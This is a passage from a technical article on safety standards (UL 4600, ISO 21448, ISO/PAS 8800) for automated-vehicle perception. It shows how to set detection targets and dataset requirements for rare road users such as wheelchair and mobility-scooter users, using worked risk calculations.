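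The third edition also covers the effects of incorrect, incomplete or biased data, including training data, test data and field reports. A training set with 40,000 pedestrians and six mobility scooters would be incomplete in this sense. A test set drawn from the same recordings would not reveal the problem, because it would contain hardly any scooters either.

The scope also includes changes in object types over the life of the vehicle. An ontology complete at launch becomes incomplete when a new kind of scooter goes on sale. Neither the scope nor the review by Hoss and colleagues mentions a specific rule for objects that fit no class. A developer could add a general obstacle class and label unfamiliar objects with it in the test data, so that the false negative rate includes them.

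UL lists no changes to the requirements of Section 8 in the second edition apart from the revisions on sensors and object tracking. This suggests that Clause 8.4.1 was kept, but only the current text can confirm this, particularly because tracking is closely connected with detection. UL Standards & Engagement's *Second Edition of UL 4600 Published* also mentions changes to hazard logs, where a rare road user would first be recorded. The third edition has 291 pages, only ten more than the first.

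### Deriving the classes from traffic law

A developer has to justify the classes in the ontology as well as list them. Mori and colleagues offer a way to justify them, although they did not design it for UL 4600. Their basic idea is that a vehicle must tell two objects apart if the law requires it to behave differently towards them.

Mori and colleagues start by extracting from a legal text every requirement on the vehicle's behaviour, together with the objects it involves. They use the German road traffic regulations and assume an ordinary car of less than two tonnes. For example, the rule that vehicles must let pedestrians cross at pedestrian crossings creates a duty towards pedestrians, and it also means the car has to perceive the crossing and the carriageway. They add implicit requirements, such as avoiding collisions with harmful objects.

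Each object type then has a set of requirements. General types pass theirs on to more specific ones, so a bus inherits everything that applies to vehicles. Types with identical sets merge into one legal category. In a simplified example:

- A wild animal has the set {avoid collision}.
- A deer has the same set, so it merges with "wild animal".
- A pedestrian has the set {avoid collision, give way at crossings}, which is different, so "pedestrian" is a category of its own.

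The categories form a tree. The root contains objects to which no requirement applies, and each new category goes below an existing one whose requirements it includes. "Pedestrian" would go below "wild animal" because every requirement for wild animals also applies to pedestrians, and pedestrians have additional requirements. If a category could go in several places, the penalties in the German catalogue of fines determine where it goes.

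The second step adds categories for collision safety. Traffic law does not rank collisions, so Mori and colleagues separate vulnerable road users from other vehicles, and obstacles that could injure someone from those that probably could not. They also distinguish objects that tend to move erratically, such as animals.

In the third step, Mori and colleagues add categories that make labelling and perception easier. For example, trees and walls may impose the same duties on a car but look very different. The team took 55 of these categories from the legal text and 25 from existing datasets.

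Their results contain 39 legal categories, 6 for collision safety and 80 for perception, but their discussion gives 49 for the first two groups combined and 100 for perception. On either count, the tree is much larger than the class lists of the datasets they compared it with. The largest of these had 23 classes for object detection and 66 for segmentation, which assigns a class to every pixel.

The tree also helps to show which confusions matter. Mori and colleagues found that most errors between legal categories lead directly to a breach of traffic rules. They found only two cases where a car could safely treat one category as another. An ordinary detection score ignores the direction of an error, but they point out that it matters, since mistaking a child for a dog may be worse than the reverse.

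The legal step may not produce a separate class for mobility scooters. The German rule on pedestrian crossings also names people in wheelchairs and motorised wheelchairs, so at a crossing the car has the same duties to a scooter rider as to a pedestrian. Riders get their own category only if another rule treats them differently, for example on the carriageway. Otherwise they merge with pedestrians, and the score for the combined class can hide how well the system recognises them. The perception step can separate them again, but only if the legal text or one of the datasets names them. Developers using the method should therefore check each merged class for members that look very different.

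The method has other gaps. Mori and colleagues tried it on only one country's law, and they left out the different types of traffic signs, of which there may be more than 300. They also left out relations between objects and attributes that change, such as the colour of a traffic light. They justify the tree by argument and acknowledge that it still needs validation for actual driving. But unlike a class list copied from a public dataset, the tree gives an assessor a reason for each class that the assessor can dispute.

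### The entries for a mobility scooter

A robotaxi developer could bring this together in the following entries. The subjects come from UL 4600, and the content is invented:

| Subject | What the developer argues | Possible evidence |
|---|---|---|
| ODD | Riders may appear on any street in the service area, including on the carriageway | Street surveys and local traffic law |
| Hazards | The log covers hitting a rider, passing too close and braking hard for a ghost scooter | Hazard analysis and crash reports |
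| Ontology | Scooters have their own class, or the pedestrian class explicitly includes them | The duties that traffic law imposes towards riders |
| Sensing | The sensors pick up a low, seated figure from far enough away to stop | Track tests by day and night |
| Perception | The system seldom misses riders or mistakes them for something else | Error rates for scooters alone |
| Machine learning | Training and test data contain enough riders, including some under rain canopies | Counts by scooter type, viewing angle and lighting |
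| Unfamiliar models | The vehicle brakes for a scooter that it cannot classify | Tests with models absent from the training data |

After release, a safety performance indicator would show whether these claims still hold.

The entries depend on one another. Suppose the developer includes scooter riders in the pedestrian class, and the planner assumes that pedestrians walk at 5 km/h. In three seconds, a pedestrian covers about 4 m, but a scooter at 12 km/h covers 10 m, enough to reach the middle of the road from the pavement. Even with perfect detection, the planner would predict the rider's position about 6 m too far back. The ontology therefore needs either a separate class for scooter riders or an attribute that gives the planner their higher speed.

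A complete set of entries does not guarantee scooter riders a particular level of protection. According to *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, acceptability in UL 4600 depends on the item's overall risk, not on individual risks. Prompt 6.1.1.3.a helps riders in one way, because the developer has to estimate a risk before adding it to the total. But if the vehicle seldom meets a scooter, scooters add little to that total, however dangerous each encounter is. The people who write the safety case define "safe" and can set a separate limit for each group of road users, but they don't have to do so in order to add up the risks.

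### Whether long lists help

The main argument for long prompt lists is that they pass on lessons a new team would otherwise learn from crashes. Koopman told Mobility Engineering Technology that medical devices have similar standards, and that the one for infusion pumps helps developers avoid overlooking known hazards. Fratrik and Nneji use the phrase "seeded hazard lists", which suggests that each team starts with a list and adds to it. A panel of 31 experts voted on the first edition after hundreds of comments, so the lists draw on more experience than most companies have. Czarnecki's catalogue also supports this argument, since most of its entries came from recordings of real events.

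Developers may treat the prompts as boxes to tick. A team could write "mobility scooters: considered, see test report" and move on, even if the report covers only a single scooter on a sunny afternoon. The assessment process may not catch this, because an entry with a valid reference to weak evidence is still complete and traceable. According to the *Frequently Asked Questions*, the independent assessor mainly audits the safety case for those two properties, while experts from the development team carry out the substantive technical assessment.

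UL 4600 requires an argument in response to each prompt, not just a tick, but with hundreds of prompts, a team has little time for each. Nat Beuse, then head of safety at Uber's self-driving unit and a member of the panel, told Mobility Engineering Technology, "You can't pick up UL 4600 and design a vehicle to it." The lists are most useful for keeping teams from overlooking something. They do much less to ensure good work on each prompt, which depends on the evidence and the people who judge it.

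UL also says that the lists are incomplete, but a team that has worked through all of them may feel that it has finished. Their age makes this worse. The *Frequently Asked Questions* predicted a new edition every year or two, but the American National Standards Institute (ANSI) still lists the March 2023 edition as the most recent. If a new type of mobility scooter came onto the market in 2024, it will be in a safety case only if the developer's own team added it.

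## Setting a target for one class or one condition

A developer who writes in a safety case that the system "seldom" misses mobility scooters will have to say how seldom. One way to find the number is to start from the harm that the whole vehicle may cause and work down to the errors that one detector may make. ISO 21448 covers the top of this calculation and ISO/PAS 8800 the bottom. The number changes form on the way, as in this invented example for wheelchair users, whom the vehicle meets once in 1,000 hours:

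| Term | What it limits | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance criterion | Risk from the vehicle | At most one injured wheelchair user in 20 million hours of driving |
| Validation target | Something a test can measure | At most one failure to brake for a wheelchair user in 2 million hours |
| Performance target | Errors of one element | The perception system misses at most one wheelchair user in 2,000 |
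| AI safety requirement | Errors of the AI system, in terms its developers can verify | The camera detector misses at most 1.3% of wheelchair users within 40 m, by day and at dusk |

Each step down needs an estimate. For example, the step from the acceptance criterion to the validation target relies on an estimate that one in ten failures to brake injures somebody.

### Acceptance criteria in Clause 6

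Clause 6 of ISO 21448 starts from hazardous behaviours of the vehicle, such as failing to brake for a person in the road. Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025) explain in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* that a team may then screen out a behaviour only if every hazard it creates is either generally controllable or harmless, and that the analysis extends beyond the ODD.

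Putze (2023), in *Towards a Quantitative SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems*, notes that Clause 6 of ISO 21448 treats severity and controllability as yes-or-no questions and leaves out exposure, meaning how often the vehicle is in a situation where the behaviour could do harm. ISO 26262 grades all three. Putze objects that ISO gives no general reason for the simplification. It still benefits wheelchair users, because a team cannot exclude them at this stage on the ground that the vehicle seldom meets them.

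The team then sets acceptance criteria for the behaviours that remain. These may be qualitative, but the principles that ISO mentions for choosing them are all quantitative:

- GAMAB, from the French for "globally at least as good", compares the new system with an existing one.
- A positive risk balance requires the system to cause less harm than human drivers.
- ALARP, "as low as reasonably practicable", requires developers to keep reducing the risk until the effort becomes disproportionate.
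- MEM, "minimum endogenous mortality", forbids a noticeable addition to the death rate of the age group that is least likely to die.

Developers may also use other principles. A proposal in Fraunhofer IKS's *What is an acceptable risk?* (2025) aims at "effectively no fleet incidents".

These are all ways of choosing a number, but they don't specify what the number applies to. ISO defines an acceptance criterion as a "criterion representing the absence of an unreasonable level of risk". *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* found that ISO uses the term for hazardous behaviours, hazards, hazardous events and the intended functionality as a whole. A developer can therefore write one criterion for all collisions with people, or a separate one for wheelchair users.

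Betschinske and colleagues repeat the whole calculation for each hazardous behaviour. But failing to detect a pedestrian, a wheelchair user or an overturned lorry can lead to the same behaviour, not braking for an obstacle, so even this procedure can set one target for all three.

The worked example in the informative Annex C has the same limitation. It concerns an emergency braking system that stops the car for no reason, so that another car may hit it from behind. Betschinske and colleagues explain that these false stops must not happen more often than human drivers cause rear-end collisions. The developer divides the distance that all vehicles travel in a year by the number of rear-end collisions. With invented figures of 700 billion km and 200,000 collisions, that gives one collision per 3.5 million km, and a safety factor of 2 would raise the requirement to 7 million km between false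 stops. This requirement covers all causes of false braking together, so a car that brakes for every billboard showing a person could still meet it if such billboards are rare enough.

Annex C.2 also contains a formula that connects harm to behaviour:

harm rate = rate of the hazardous behaviour × probability of a situation in which it can do harm × probability that nobody prevents the harm × probability of the given severity

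If the last three factors are 0.2, 0.1 and 0.5, their product is 0.01, and a limit of 10⁻⁷ harms per hour allows the behaviour once in 100,000 hours. Putze criticises the formula for its careless use of conditional probabilities and for assuming that field data supply them. The formula also assumes that each behaviour leads to one kind of harm. In Putze's counterexample, a vehicle swerves to avoid sheets of ice falling from a lorry. It might hit a car in the next lane, roll over on an icy road or meet oncoming traffic, so this one manoeuvre needs several calculations.

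### From the vehicle to the AI system

Clause 9 of ISO/PAS 8800, about 15 pages long, covers deriving AI safety requirements. The headings for supervised learning, where a model learns from labelled examples, start with managing uncertainty, continue with refining the definition of the input space and restricting output insufficiencies, and end with "Metrics, measurements and threshold design".

For wheelchair users, a developer might refine the input space from "people" to "people, including seated figures in manual and powered wheelchairs, by day and at dusk". The output insufficiency to restrict could be failing to detect such a person within 40 m in time to brake. The metric would be the share of encounters in which this happens, and the threshold would be the highest share the developer accepts. Without the refinement, the same procedure produces a single threshold for "people".

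No published account of the three documents reports that they require a separate target for each object class or prescribe a figure for any class. UL 4600 does not set an acceptable level of risk even for the vehicle as a whole. Putze remarks that the binding part of ISO 21448 contains few requirements compared with other standards, and *Decomposition and Quantification of SOTIF Requirements for Perception Systems of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) finds "minimal quantitative guidance" in it. ISO/PAS 8800 has a subclause on the role of quantitative targets and qualitative arguments, which suggests that developers are expected to support numerical targets with qualitative arguments.

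### Dividing the risk between two classes

The harm that a vehicle causes by missing objects is a sum over all object classes:

harm rate = Σ (encounters per hour × probability of a miss × probability that a miss causes harm)

Suppose a developer allows 5 × 10⁻⁸ harms per hour for pedestrians on foot and the same for wheelchair users, and that a miss causes harm with a probability of 0.1 in both classes. The permitted probability of a miss is then:

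- **Pedestrians**, met once an hour: 5 × 10⁻⁸ ÷ (1 × 0.1) = 5 × 10⁻⁷, or 1 in 2 million.
- **Wheelchair users**, met once in 1,000 hours: 5 × 10⁻⁸ ÷ (0.001 × 0.1) = 5 × 10⁻⁴, or 1 in 2,000.

The target for the rarer class is 1,000 times looser. For a class that the vehicle meets once in 2 million hours, the permitted probability reaches 1, so the vehicle could miss every member of that class and still meet the target.

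The target depends directly on the encounter rate. If the vehicle actually meets a wheelchair user every 200 hours, the target should be 1 in 10,000. Putze proposes a similar sum over triggering conditions, behaviours and hazardous events, and compares possible data sources for each factor. Proving grounds and simulation can show how the vehicle behaves once a triggering condition is present, but Putze rates both, along with traffic data, as unsuitable for estimating how often the condition occurs. Estimating frequency is easier for an object class, because a developer can count wheelchair users in fleet recordings, provided that the software or a human labeller recognises them.

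### Low total risk, unequal shares

Equal budgets for the two classes give their members very unequal risks. Suppose a fleet drives 10 million hours a year in a region with a million pedestrians and 1,000 wheelchair users, all of whom meet the vehicles equally often. Each class then suffers one harm every two years on average, so a pedestrian's annual risk is 1 in 2 million and a wheelchair user's is 1 in 2,000.

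*Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, by Koopman and the law professor William Widen, argues that a low net risk is not enough if one group bears more of it. To extend the example, suppose that human drivers on the same roads harm pedestrians at a rate of 2 × 10⁻⁷ per hour and wheelchair users at 1 × 10⁻⁹ per hour. The automated vehicle harms each class at 5 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, which roughly halves the total harm. It therefore achieves a positive risk balance, but it harms wheelchair users at 50 times the rate that human drivers do.

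The criterion for BMW's first system that lets drivers take their eyes off the road was a positive risk balance. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) explains that activating the system has to reduce risk on average. It compares the system's injury rates at three levels of severity with those of human drivers, but does not require a separate balance for each group of road users.

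Defenders of net risk can reply that engineers should work where they prevent the most harm. If the vehicle misses each class with a probability of 1 in a million, halving the misses of pedestrians prevents 1,000 times as much harm as halving the misses of wheelchair users. Holding back a vehicle that halves total harm also leaves human drivers to hit more people in the meantime, most of them pedestrians. And there is no natural place to stop dividing people into groups. Engineers could narrow wheelchair users to wheelchair users at dusk, then to wheelchair users at dusk with umbrellas, until each group is too small for anyone to prove that the vehicle meets a strict target. Even for wheelchair users as a whole, a vehicle would have to drive a billion hours to encounter a million of them.

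They can also blame the equal budgets for the bad result. The same total of 10⁻⁷ harms per hour allows other divisions:

| How the developer divides the total | Permitted misses of pedestrians | Permitted misses of wheelchair users |
|---|---|---|
| Equal harm per hour for each class | 1 in 2 million | 1 in 2,000 |
| In proportion to the harm that human drivers cause | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 200,000 |
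| Same probability of a miss for everyone | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 1 million |

Moving from the first row to the second makes the target for wheelchair users 100 times stricter and the target for pedestrians half as strict. Both classes are then about twice as safe as with human drivers. This answers much of the objection, but a criterion based only on the total cannot distinguish between the three rows, so the developer also needs a rule for sharing the risk. Of the four principles ISO mentions, MEM is closest to such a rule because it concerns the risk to an individual.

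A net-risk calculation can also leave a rare scenario with no target. Werling and colleagues let a team assume that the vehicle behaves hazardously every time a short-lived scenario occurs. If the resulting harm is a small fraction of the acceptance criterion, the team may accept it and take no measures. This is sensible when the scenario threatens everybody equally, but if the scenario is "a wheelchair user crosses", the team has accepted that the vehicle will never brake for wheelchair users.

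Setting a limit for each vulnerable group, in addition to the limit on the total, would prevent this. In *Freigabeargumentation hochautomatisierter Nutzfahrzeuge im Vergleich zum menschlichen Fahrer*, a dissertation on driverless lorries, Plaum (2025) reaches the related conclusion that a full comparison with a human driver needs criteria for behaviour in particular scenarios as well as for aggregate behaviour. Those scenarios could include a wheelchair user crossing the road, but someone would have to specify that scenario.

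### What counts as a miss

The calculation so far counts encounters, while detector scores usually count objects in single images, and the results can differ greatly. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) considers a car approaching another that has stopped. The tracker, which follows objects from image to image, loses the stopped car after nine consecutive missed detections, and five more lead to a crash. A single missed detection is harmless in this example because a crash requires 14 in a row.

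The detector from the opening example misses wheelchair users in 60% of images. If misses were independent between images, the probability of missing a wheelchair user in all 14 images of a run would be 0.6¹⁴, or about 0.08%, which is not far above the target of 1 in 2,000 (0.05%). But a seated figure looks much the same from one image to the next, so a detector that misses it once is likely to miss it again. In the worst case, the detector misses 60% of wheelchair users throughout the encounter, 1,200 times as many as the target permits. A recall of 40% is compatible with both results, so a target for recall in single images needs evidence about how misses cluster.

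Redundant sensors allow a less strict target for each detector. In an example from Werling and colleagues, a vehicle brakes for a pedestrian if at least two of its three sensors detect one. In 1,000 encounters, the three sensors miss 0, 1 and 2 pedestrians respectively. If the sensors fail independently, the estimated probability that at least two miss the same pedestrian is 1.1 × 10⁻⁵, or about 1 in 90,000. The same method gives an estimated miss rate of about 1 in 300 for the worst sensor alone.

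Three equally good sensors could meet the target of 1 in 2,000 for wheelchair users if each missed no more than 1.3% of them. The AI safety requirement in the first table comes from this limit. For pedestrians, with a target of 1 in 2 million, the limit per sensor would be 0.04%. Even the 1.3% limit requires the detector to find 98.7% of wheelchair users, more than the 97% of common objects it finds in the opening example, so a recall of 40% is too low despite the rarity of the class.

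However, a parked car or a hedge can hide a seated person from camera, lidar and radar alike. If all three sensors miss the same 1.3% of wheelchair users, the vote fails 26 times as often as the target allows. A developer who relies on redundancy therefore has to check for each class whether the sensors fail independently, because sensors that do so for pedestrians may fail together for wheelchair users.

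### Targets for particular conditions

A class target can be a misleading average. Suppose half of the encounters with wheelchair users happen at 30 km/h, where the system misses 1 in 10,000 and 2% of misses cause harm. The other half happen at 60 km/h, where it misses 9 in 10,000 and 18% of misses cause harm. The averages are 5 in 10,000 and 10%, exactly the values in the calculation above. But the harm per encounter is 8.2 × 10⁻⁵ instead of 5 × 10⁻⁵, so the vehicle exceeds its budget by 64% while meeting its target. Multiplying the averages underestimates the harm because higher speed makes a miss more likely and also makes each miss more likely to cause harm. For such cases, Werling and colleagues recommend using cautious estimates or dividing the encounters into narrower scenarios.

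The idea of setting targets by situation predates ISO/PAS 8800. In *Towards a Framework to Manage Perceptual Uncertainty for Safe Automated Driving*, Czarnecki and Salay (2019) wanted developers to specify detection range, timing and permissible uncertainty for each scenario. For pedestrians, developers would also list features that affect perception, such as clothing, lighting and how much of the person is visible.

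*The missing link* (Salay et al., 2021) develops this into a template for safety cases. It classifies misperceptions by the vehicle-level hazard, the context in which perception has to work, and the pattern of the error. For example, the hazard might be hitting a person who is crossing, the context a seated figure at dusk, and the error pattern missing the figure until it is too late to brake. Each combination supports a specific claim in the safety case, with its own metric and with test data drawn from that hazard and context. The metric counts only hazardous errors, whereas ordinary recall counts a missed pedestrian far away on the pavement the same as one directly in front of the vehicle.

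Setting a separate limit for each combination of hazard, context and error pattern is the most direct published answer to the problem of the average score, because good results in daylight cannot compensate for misses at dusk. But five hazards, eight contexts and three error patterns already make 120 combinations, and each needs data and a justified limit. The template helps a developer decide where a limit belongs, but someone still has to decide how much of the vehicle's total risk to allow for each combination.

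Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, show how large the differences between conditions can be. Their method divides the ODD into situations, such as "foggy, dawn or dusk", and estimates performance separately in each one. It then weights the situations by how often they occur to obtain an overall figure. They tested it on a current object detector with a large public set of driving images. The results for people were:

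| Situation | People in the images | Found | Estimated recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 24,650 | 16,101 | 65.3% |
| Clear, daytime | 4,242 | 2,758 | 65.0% |
| Rainy, night | 375 | 218 | 58.1% |
| Foggy, dawn or dusk | 22 | 5 | 25.0% |

The estimates differ slightly from the raw shares because the method starts with a neutral assumption equivalent to one success and one failure. This matters most when data are scarce. For example, the detector missed the only case of a lorry on a foggy night. A simple count would give a recall of 0%, but the method gives an expected recall of 33% with very high uncertainty.

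Herd and colleagues distinguish situations where recall is clearly too low from those where it seems adequate but the data are too sparse to confirm it, and they put fog at dawn or dusk in the second group. That classification is generous, because recall two standard deviations above the estimate is still only about 42%, far below the overall figure. The data suggest poor detection as well as a shortage of images. Either way, the developer could restrict the vehicle's use in fog or collect more foggy images.

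An engineer needs a required value to judge whether 58% on a rainy night is enough. CUBICS does not derive that value, but estimates performance once somebody has set it. It also treats all misses within a situation alike, including those of distant or mostly hidden people, so its recall figures do not give the probability of missing somebody for a whole encounter. The number of situations also grows quickly as conditions are added. Herd and colleagues warn that dozens of conditions would leave many combinations with hardly any data, and that the starting assumption would dominate the estimates for those combinations.

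### Who supplies the breakdown

Werling and colleagues object that ISO/PAS 8800 assumes somebody has already done the hardest part of the work, which is to break down the vehicle's acceptance criterion into error rates and assign them to the AI component under ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. They write that ISO 21448 suggests such a breakdown for Level 3 and above but is vague about how to do it.

The objection applies only from Level 3, where the system drives without constant supervision. At lower levels the driver can correct many errors, so a developer can set a failure rate for the vehicle and test it directly. Werling and colleagues give the example of a lane-keeping assistant with limited steering force that may fail once in 1,000 hours. A driverless vehicle needs a far lower rate. Developers cannot realistically demonstrate that rate by testing the finished vehicle, so they must set targets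 for components.

ISO could reasonably answer that the breakdown depends on the design. In the voting example, the same vehicle target allows each of three independent sensors to miss 1.3% of wheelchair users, but allows a camera that is the vehicle's only sensor to miss just 0.05%. A standard that prescribed one figure for cameras would be wrong for one of these vehicles. It could still prescribe a method for calculating the figure, which Werling and colleagues find lacking in both ISO documents.

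*Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021) adapts a method that other safety-critical industries have long used to set failure limits for components. Analysts look for dangerous deviations and draw a fault tree, which traces each accident back to combinations of component failures. They then calculate how often each component can be allowed to fail. A learned component may need several rounds of retraining before it meets its limit.

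*Decomposition and Quantification of SOTIF Requirements for Perception Systems of Autonomous Vehicles* derives limits for errors in an object's state, such as its position or speed, from a model of collision severity. It uses a Bayesian model for errors about whether an object exists. It divides the requirements among components using the Shapley value, a formula from game theory that divides a joint result according to each participant's average contribution.

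BMW's own breakdown begins with a hazard scenario. The scenario's risk is the product of four factors: how often it occurs, how likely the hazardous behaviour is, how likely that behaviour is to lead to a collision, and how likely the collision is to cause an injury. Suppose a person steps into the lane during a traffic jam once in 10,000 hours, failing to brake leads to a collision half the time, and one collision in five causes an injury. If the vehicle never braked, the rate would be 10⁻⁵ injuries per hour. With a budget of 10⁻⁸ injuries per hour, the vehicle may fail to brake in at most 1 in 1,000 of these cases. Engineers then design the system, measure the uncertainties of its parts, and simulate many random variations of the scenario to check whether the total stays within the acceptance criterion. A sensitivity analysis shows which part they should improve or measure better.

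The framework has been used in the approval of a real product, which makes it stronger evidence than a method tested only on paper. But the product operates only in motorway traffic jams, at up to 60 km/h, and an urban robotaxi meets many more kinds of people and objects. The framework also sets a budget for each hazard scenario rather than for each object class. When Werling and colleagues identify hazards, they deliberately leave out anything that could cause the hazardous behaviour without changing its consequences. They give the example of rain, which makes a failure to brake more likely but does not change the collision's effect on the victim.

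By the same logic, a pedestrian in a dinosaur costume belongs to the scenario "person in the lane" and has no separate budget. The costume can enter the calculation later if the team identifies it as a factor that impairs perception. Otherwise, the simulation gives the costumed pedestrian the same chance of detection as anyone else.

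## Specifying data for rare classes under ISO/PAS 8800

To train a camera detector that finds 98.7% of wheelchair users, developers must collect enough images of them. Clause 11 of ISO/PAS 8800, "Data-related considerations", covers this work in about 16 pages. Hawkins (2025) gives the most detailed public account of the clause's requirements in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, a worked example on traffic signs from the British Standards Institution.

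### From safety requirement to dataset

Hawkins lists seven "shall" requirements. Three concern the dataset life cycle, which developers must define from data gathering to maintenance. This life cycle must let them revise the data when safety requirements change or the system shows weaknesses in use. Developers must also identify which properties of the data matter for safety and analyse the data for insufficiencies that could violate an AI safety requirement. The dataset requirements must address these insufficiencies and specify countermeasures. Finally, developers must ensure traceability between the dataset requirements and the AI safety requirements.

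For wheelchair users, the result might look like this, with invented figures:

| Step | Example |
|---|---|
| AI safety requirement | The camera detector misses at most 1.3% of wheelchair users within 40 m, by day and at dusk |
| Dataset insufficiency | The recordings contain 30 wheelchair users, none of them at dusk |
| Dataset requirement | Images of at least 2,000 different wheelchair users, 500 of them at dusk |
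| Countermeasure | Staged recordings with volunteers |
| Dataset verification | A count by lighting and type of wheelchair, and a check of the labels |

None of the seven requirements mentions rare classes or sets a minimum number of images. Developers have to find any shortage of rare-class images themselves, through the dataset safety analysis. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025) describes four methods for this analysis. In a hazard and operability study, for example, analysts apply guidewords such as "no", "less" and "wrong" to the data. "No" might lead them to "no wheelchair users at dusk", and "wrong" to seated figures mislabelled as cyclists. Fault tree analysis traces a hazard, such as a missed wheelchair user, back to a gap in the data, but analysts have to know the hazard first.

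It is debatable whether Clause 11 obliges developers to look for under-represented classes. In *Output Type Before Quality*, Priyadershi, Pitale and colleagues (2026) read Clause 11.1(b), on dataset insufficiencies, as covering which triggering conditions the data under-represent, but they say this is their own interpretation. Clause 11.1 also states only objectives, while the general requirements are in 11.3.

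Those requirements tie each insufficiency to an AI safety requirement that it could violate, so whether a dataset is sufficient depends largely on how the developer has written that safety requirement. If it limits misses of wheelchair users, a dataset with 30 wheelchair users is plainly insufficient. If it requires the detector to find 95% of people, and wheelchair users are 1% of people, the detector could meet it even if the dataset contained no wheelchair users. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) likewise describes requirements from ISO 21448 as influencing the data through AI safety requirements. The people who collect images may therefore never learn of a triggering condition that a team found under Clause 7 of ISO 21448, unless somebody first turns it into a safety requirement for the detector.

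### Complete data and representative data

ISO/PAS 8800 names nine safety properties of data, which Abbaspour and colleagues list as accuracy, completeness, correctness, independence, integrity, representativeness, temporality, traceability and verifiability. Balance between classes is not one of them. Completeness and representativeness matter most for rare classes, and they can conflict.

Data are complete if they cover the input space, the safety-critical scenarios and plausible disturbances. A dataset without night images is incomplete if the vehicle drives at night. *Uncertainty-Aware Measurement of Scenario Suite Representativeness for Autonomous Systems* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and colleagues, 2025) quotes the definition of representativeness from ISO/PAS 8800, under which data are representative if their distribution corresponds to the environment and is free of biases. A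 dataset needs wheelchair users at dusk to be complete, however rare they are, but it should contain very few of them to be representative.

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues use total variation distance as one of their measures of representativeness. It is half the sum of the absolute differences between each category's share of the data and its share in the real world, so 0 means a perfect match and 1 means no overlap. Suppose 1% of the people a vehicle meets use wheelchairs. A dataset with no wheelchair users has a distance of ½ × (0.01 + 0.01) = 0.01, almost a perfect match. A dataset in which half of the people use wheelchairs has a distance of 0.49. The measure is itself an aggregate metric, and leaving out a rare class barely changes it.

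The real distribution is also uncertain, because developers know it only from limited observation. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues therefore calculate a range for the distance instead of a single value. They add that ISO/PAS 8800 leaves the boundaries of the categories to other standards or to expert judgement. A developer who classifies wheelchair users as "pedestrian" would get a distance of 0 whether or not the data contain any.

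Dataset requirements can fail in the same way. Abbaspour and colleagues give three examples: a test set of at least 2,200 frames; training and validation sets of at least 10,000 images, all fully annotated; and pedestrians of whom at most 70% is hidden. A developer could meet the first two without a single wheelchair user in the data. The third is worse because it rules out a correctly labelled pedestrian who is 80% hidden behind a parked car. Such a limit may make sense if labels become guesswork beyond 70%, but the detector will still meet these people on the road. The same paper also mentions a more useful parameter, a minimum number of unique objects, which matters because ten thousand images of wheelchair users are much less valuable if they show the same five people.

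### The British traffic-sign example

Hawkins follows a camera-based detector for traffic signs from its safety requirements to its verification. The starting point is the number of stop signs that a vehicle may miss per 1,000 miles, which the system's developers derive from the vehicle-level analysis. The requirements then become more specific:

| Label | Requirement |
|---|---|
| SR1 | Detect stop signs on the planned path, in the correct location, in 95% of frames in which one is within 80 m |
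| SR2 | Report no stop sign where there is none, with a probability of more than 99% per frame |
| SR3 | Locate stop signs to within 1.2 m |
| MLR1 | Achieve a mean average precision of at least 0.90 for stop signs |
| MLR2 | Maintain MLR1 over the listed levels of rain, fog, glare, ambient light, obscuration and damage to the sign |
| DR1 | Use images that are sufficiently representative of the vehicle's own camera |
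| DR2 | Use only signs found on UK roads |
| DR3 | Draw each box around the whole sign, even if something hides part of it |
| DR4 | Have an equal number of samples for each sign in the British traffic sign regulations |
| DR5 | Have samples for each viable combination of the conditions in MLR2 |

These requirements go further than an average score in two ways. SR1 and MLR1 apply to one class that matters for safety, so good results on speed limits cannot make up for missed stop signs. MLR2 lists the conditions in which the detector has to perform and sets levels for each, such as none, low, medium and high for rain.

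Grading the conditions also shows how much data the requirements imply. The list has four levels each for rain, fog and glare, and three each for ambient light, obscuration and damage, which makes 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 combinations. Hawkins explains completeness in terms of all classes, and pairing each of the 43 classes with each combination gives 74,304 cells, more than the dataset's total of about 52,000 images. Some combinations are not viable, but most cells would still be empty or nearly empty if the team used only real images.

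The images come from German roads, although the vehicle is meant for Britain. To meet DR2, the team removed signs that do not apply in the UK. But the dataset has no images of British signs that lack a German counterpart, and DR4 requires the same number of images of every sign.

Hawkins states that the example does not address every requirement of ISO/PAS 8800. It covers a single iteration and leaves hardware faults to other work. It ends with verification of the detector, so it does not cover integration into a vehicle or monitoring in service.

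### Merging the wildlife signs

The team found too few images of warning signs for specific types of wildlife, so it merged these signs into a single class. It also discarded some of the many images of speed limit signs. Both steps make the dataset more balanced, but merging does so by changing the classes. DR4 requires equal numbers of images for each sign in the regulations, and the merged dataset meets this requirement only if the wildlife signs count as one sign.

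Merging classes can be reasonable. Under the test that Mori and colleagues apply to road users, a vehicle has to distinguish two things only if it must behave differently towards them. A vehicle that slows down and watches the roadside for every wildlife warning does not need to know whether the sign shows a deer or a toad. This argument depends on how the vehicle uses the sign, and would hold even if the team had thousands of images of each. Hawkins instead justifies merging by the shortage of images.

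The merged class can also hide a sign that the detector rarely recognises, just as overall recall hides the detector's poor performance on wheelchair users in the opening example. If most of the merged images show deer signs, the dataset looks balanced and the score good even when the detector misses most toad signs.

A developer can avoid this by keeping the original label as an attribute of each image. The detector then learns one class, and the testers can still calculate a score for each sign. The developer should also tell the people who design the rest of the vehicle that the classes have been merged, because they may have planned to use the distinction. ISO/PAS 8800 already requires developers to report cases where a system meets its requirements in only part of the input space.

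### One score for three safety requirements

MLR1 replaces limits on missed signs, false signs and position errors with one figure. Average precision is the area under a curve that plots precision, the share of detections that are correct, against recall. If two detectors locate every sign they find perfectly, both can score exactly 0.90 in very different ways:

| Detector | Stop signs found | Correct detections | Average precision |
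|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 100% | 0.90 |
| B | 100% | 90% at every confidence level | 0.90 |

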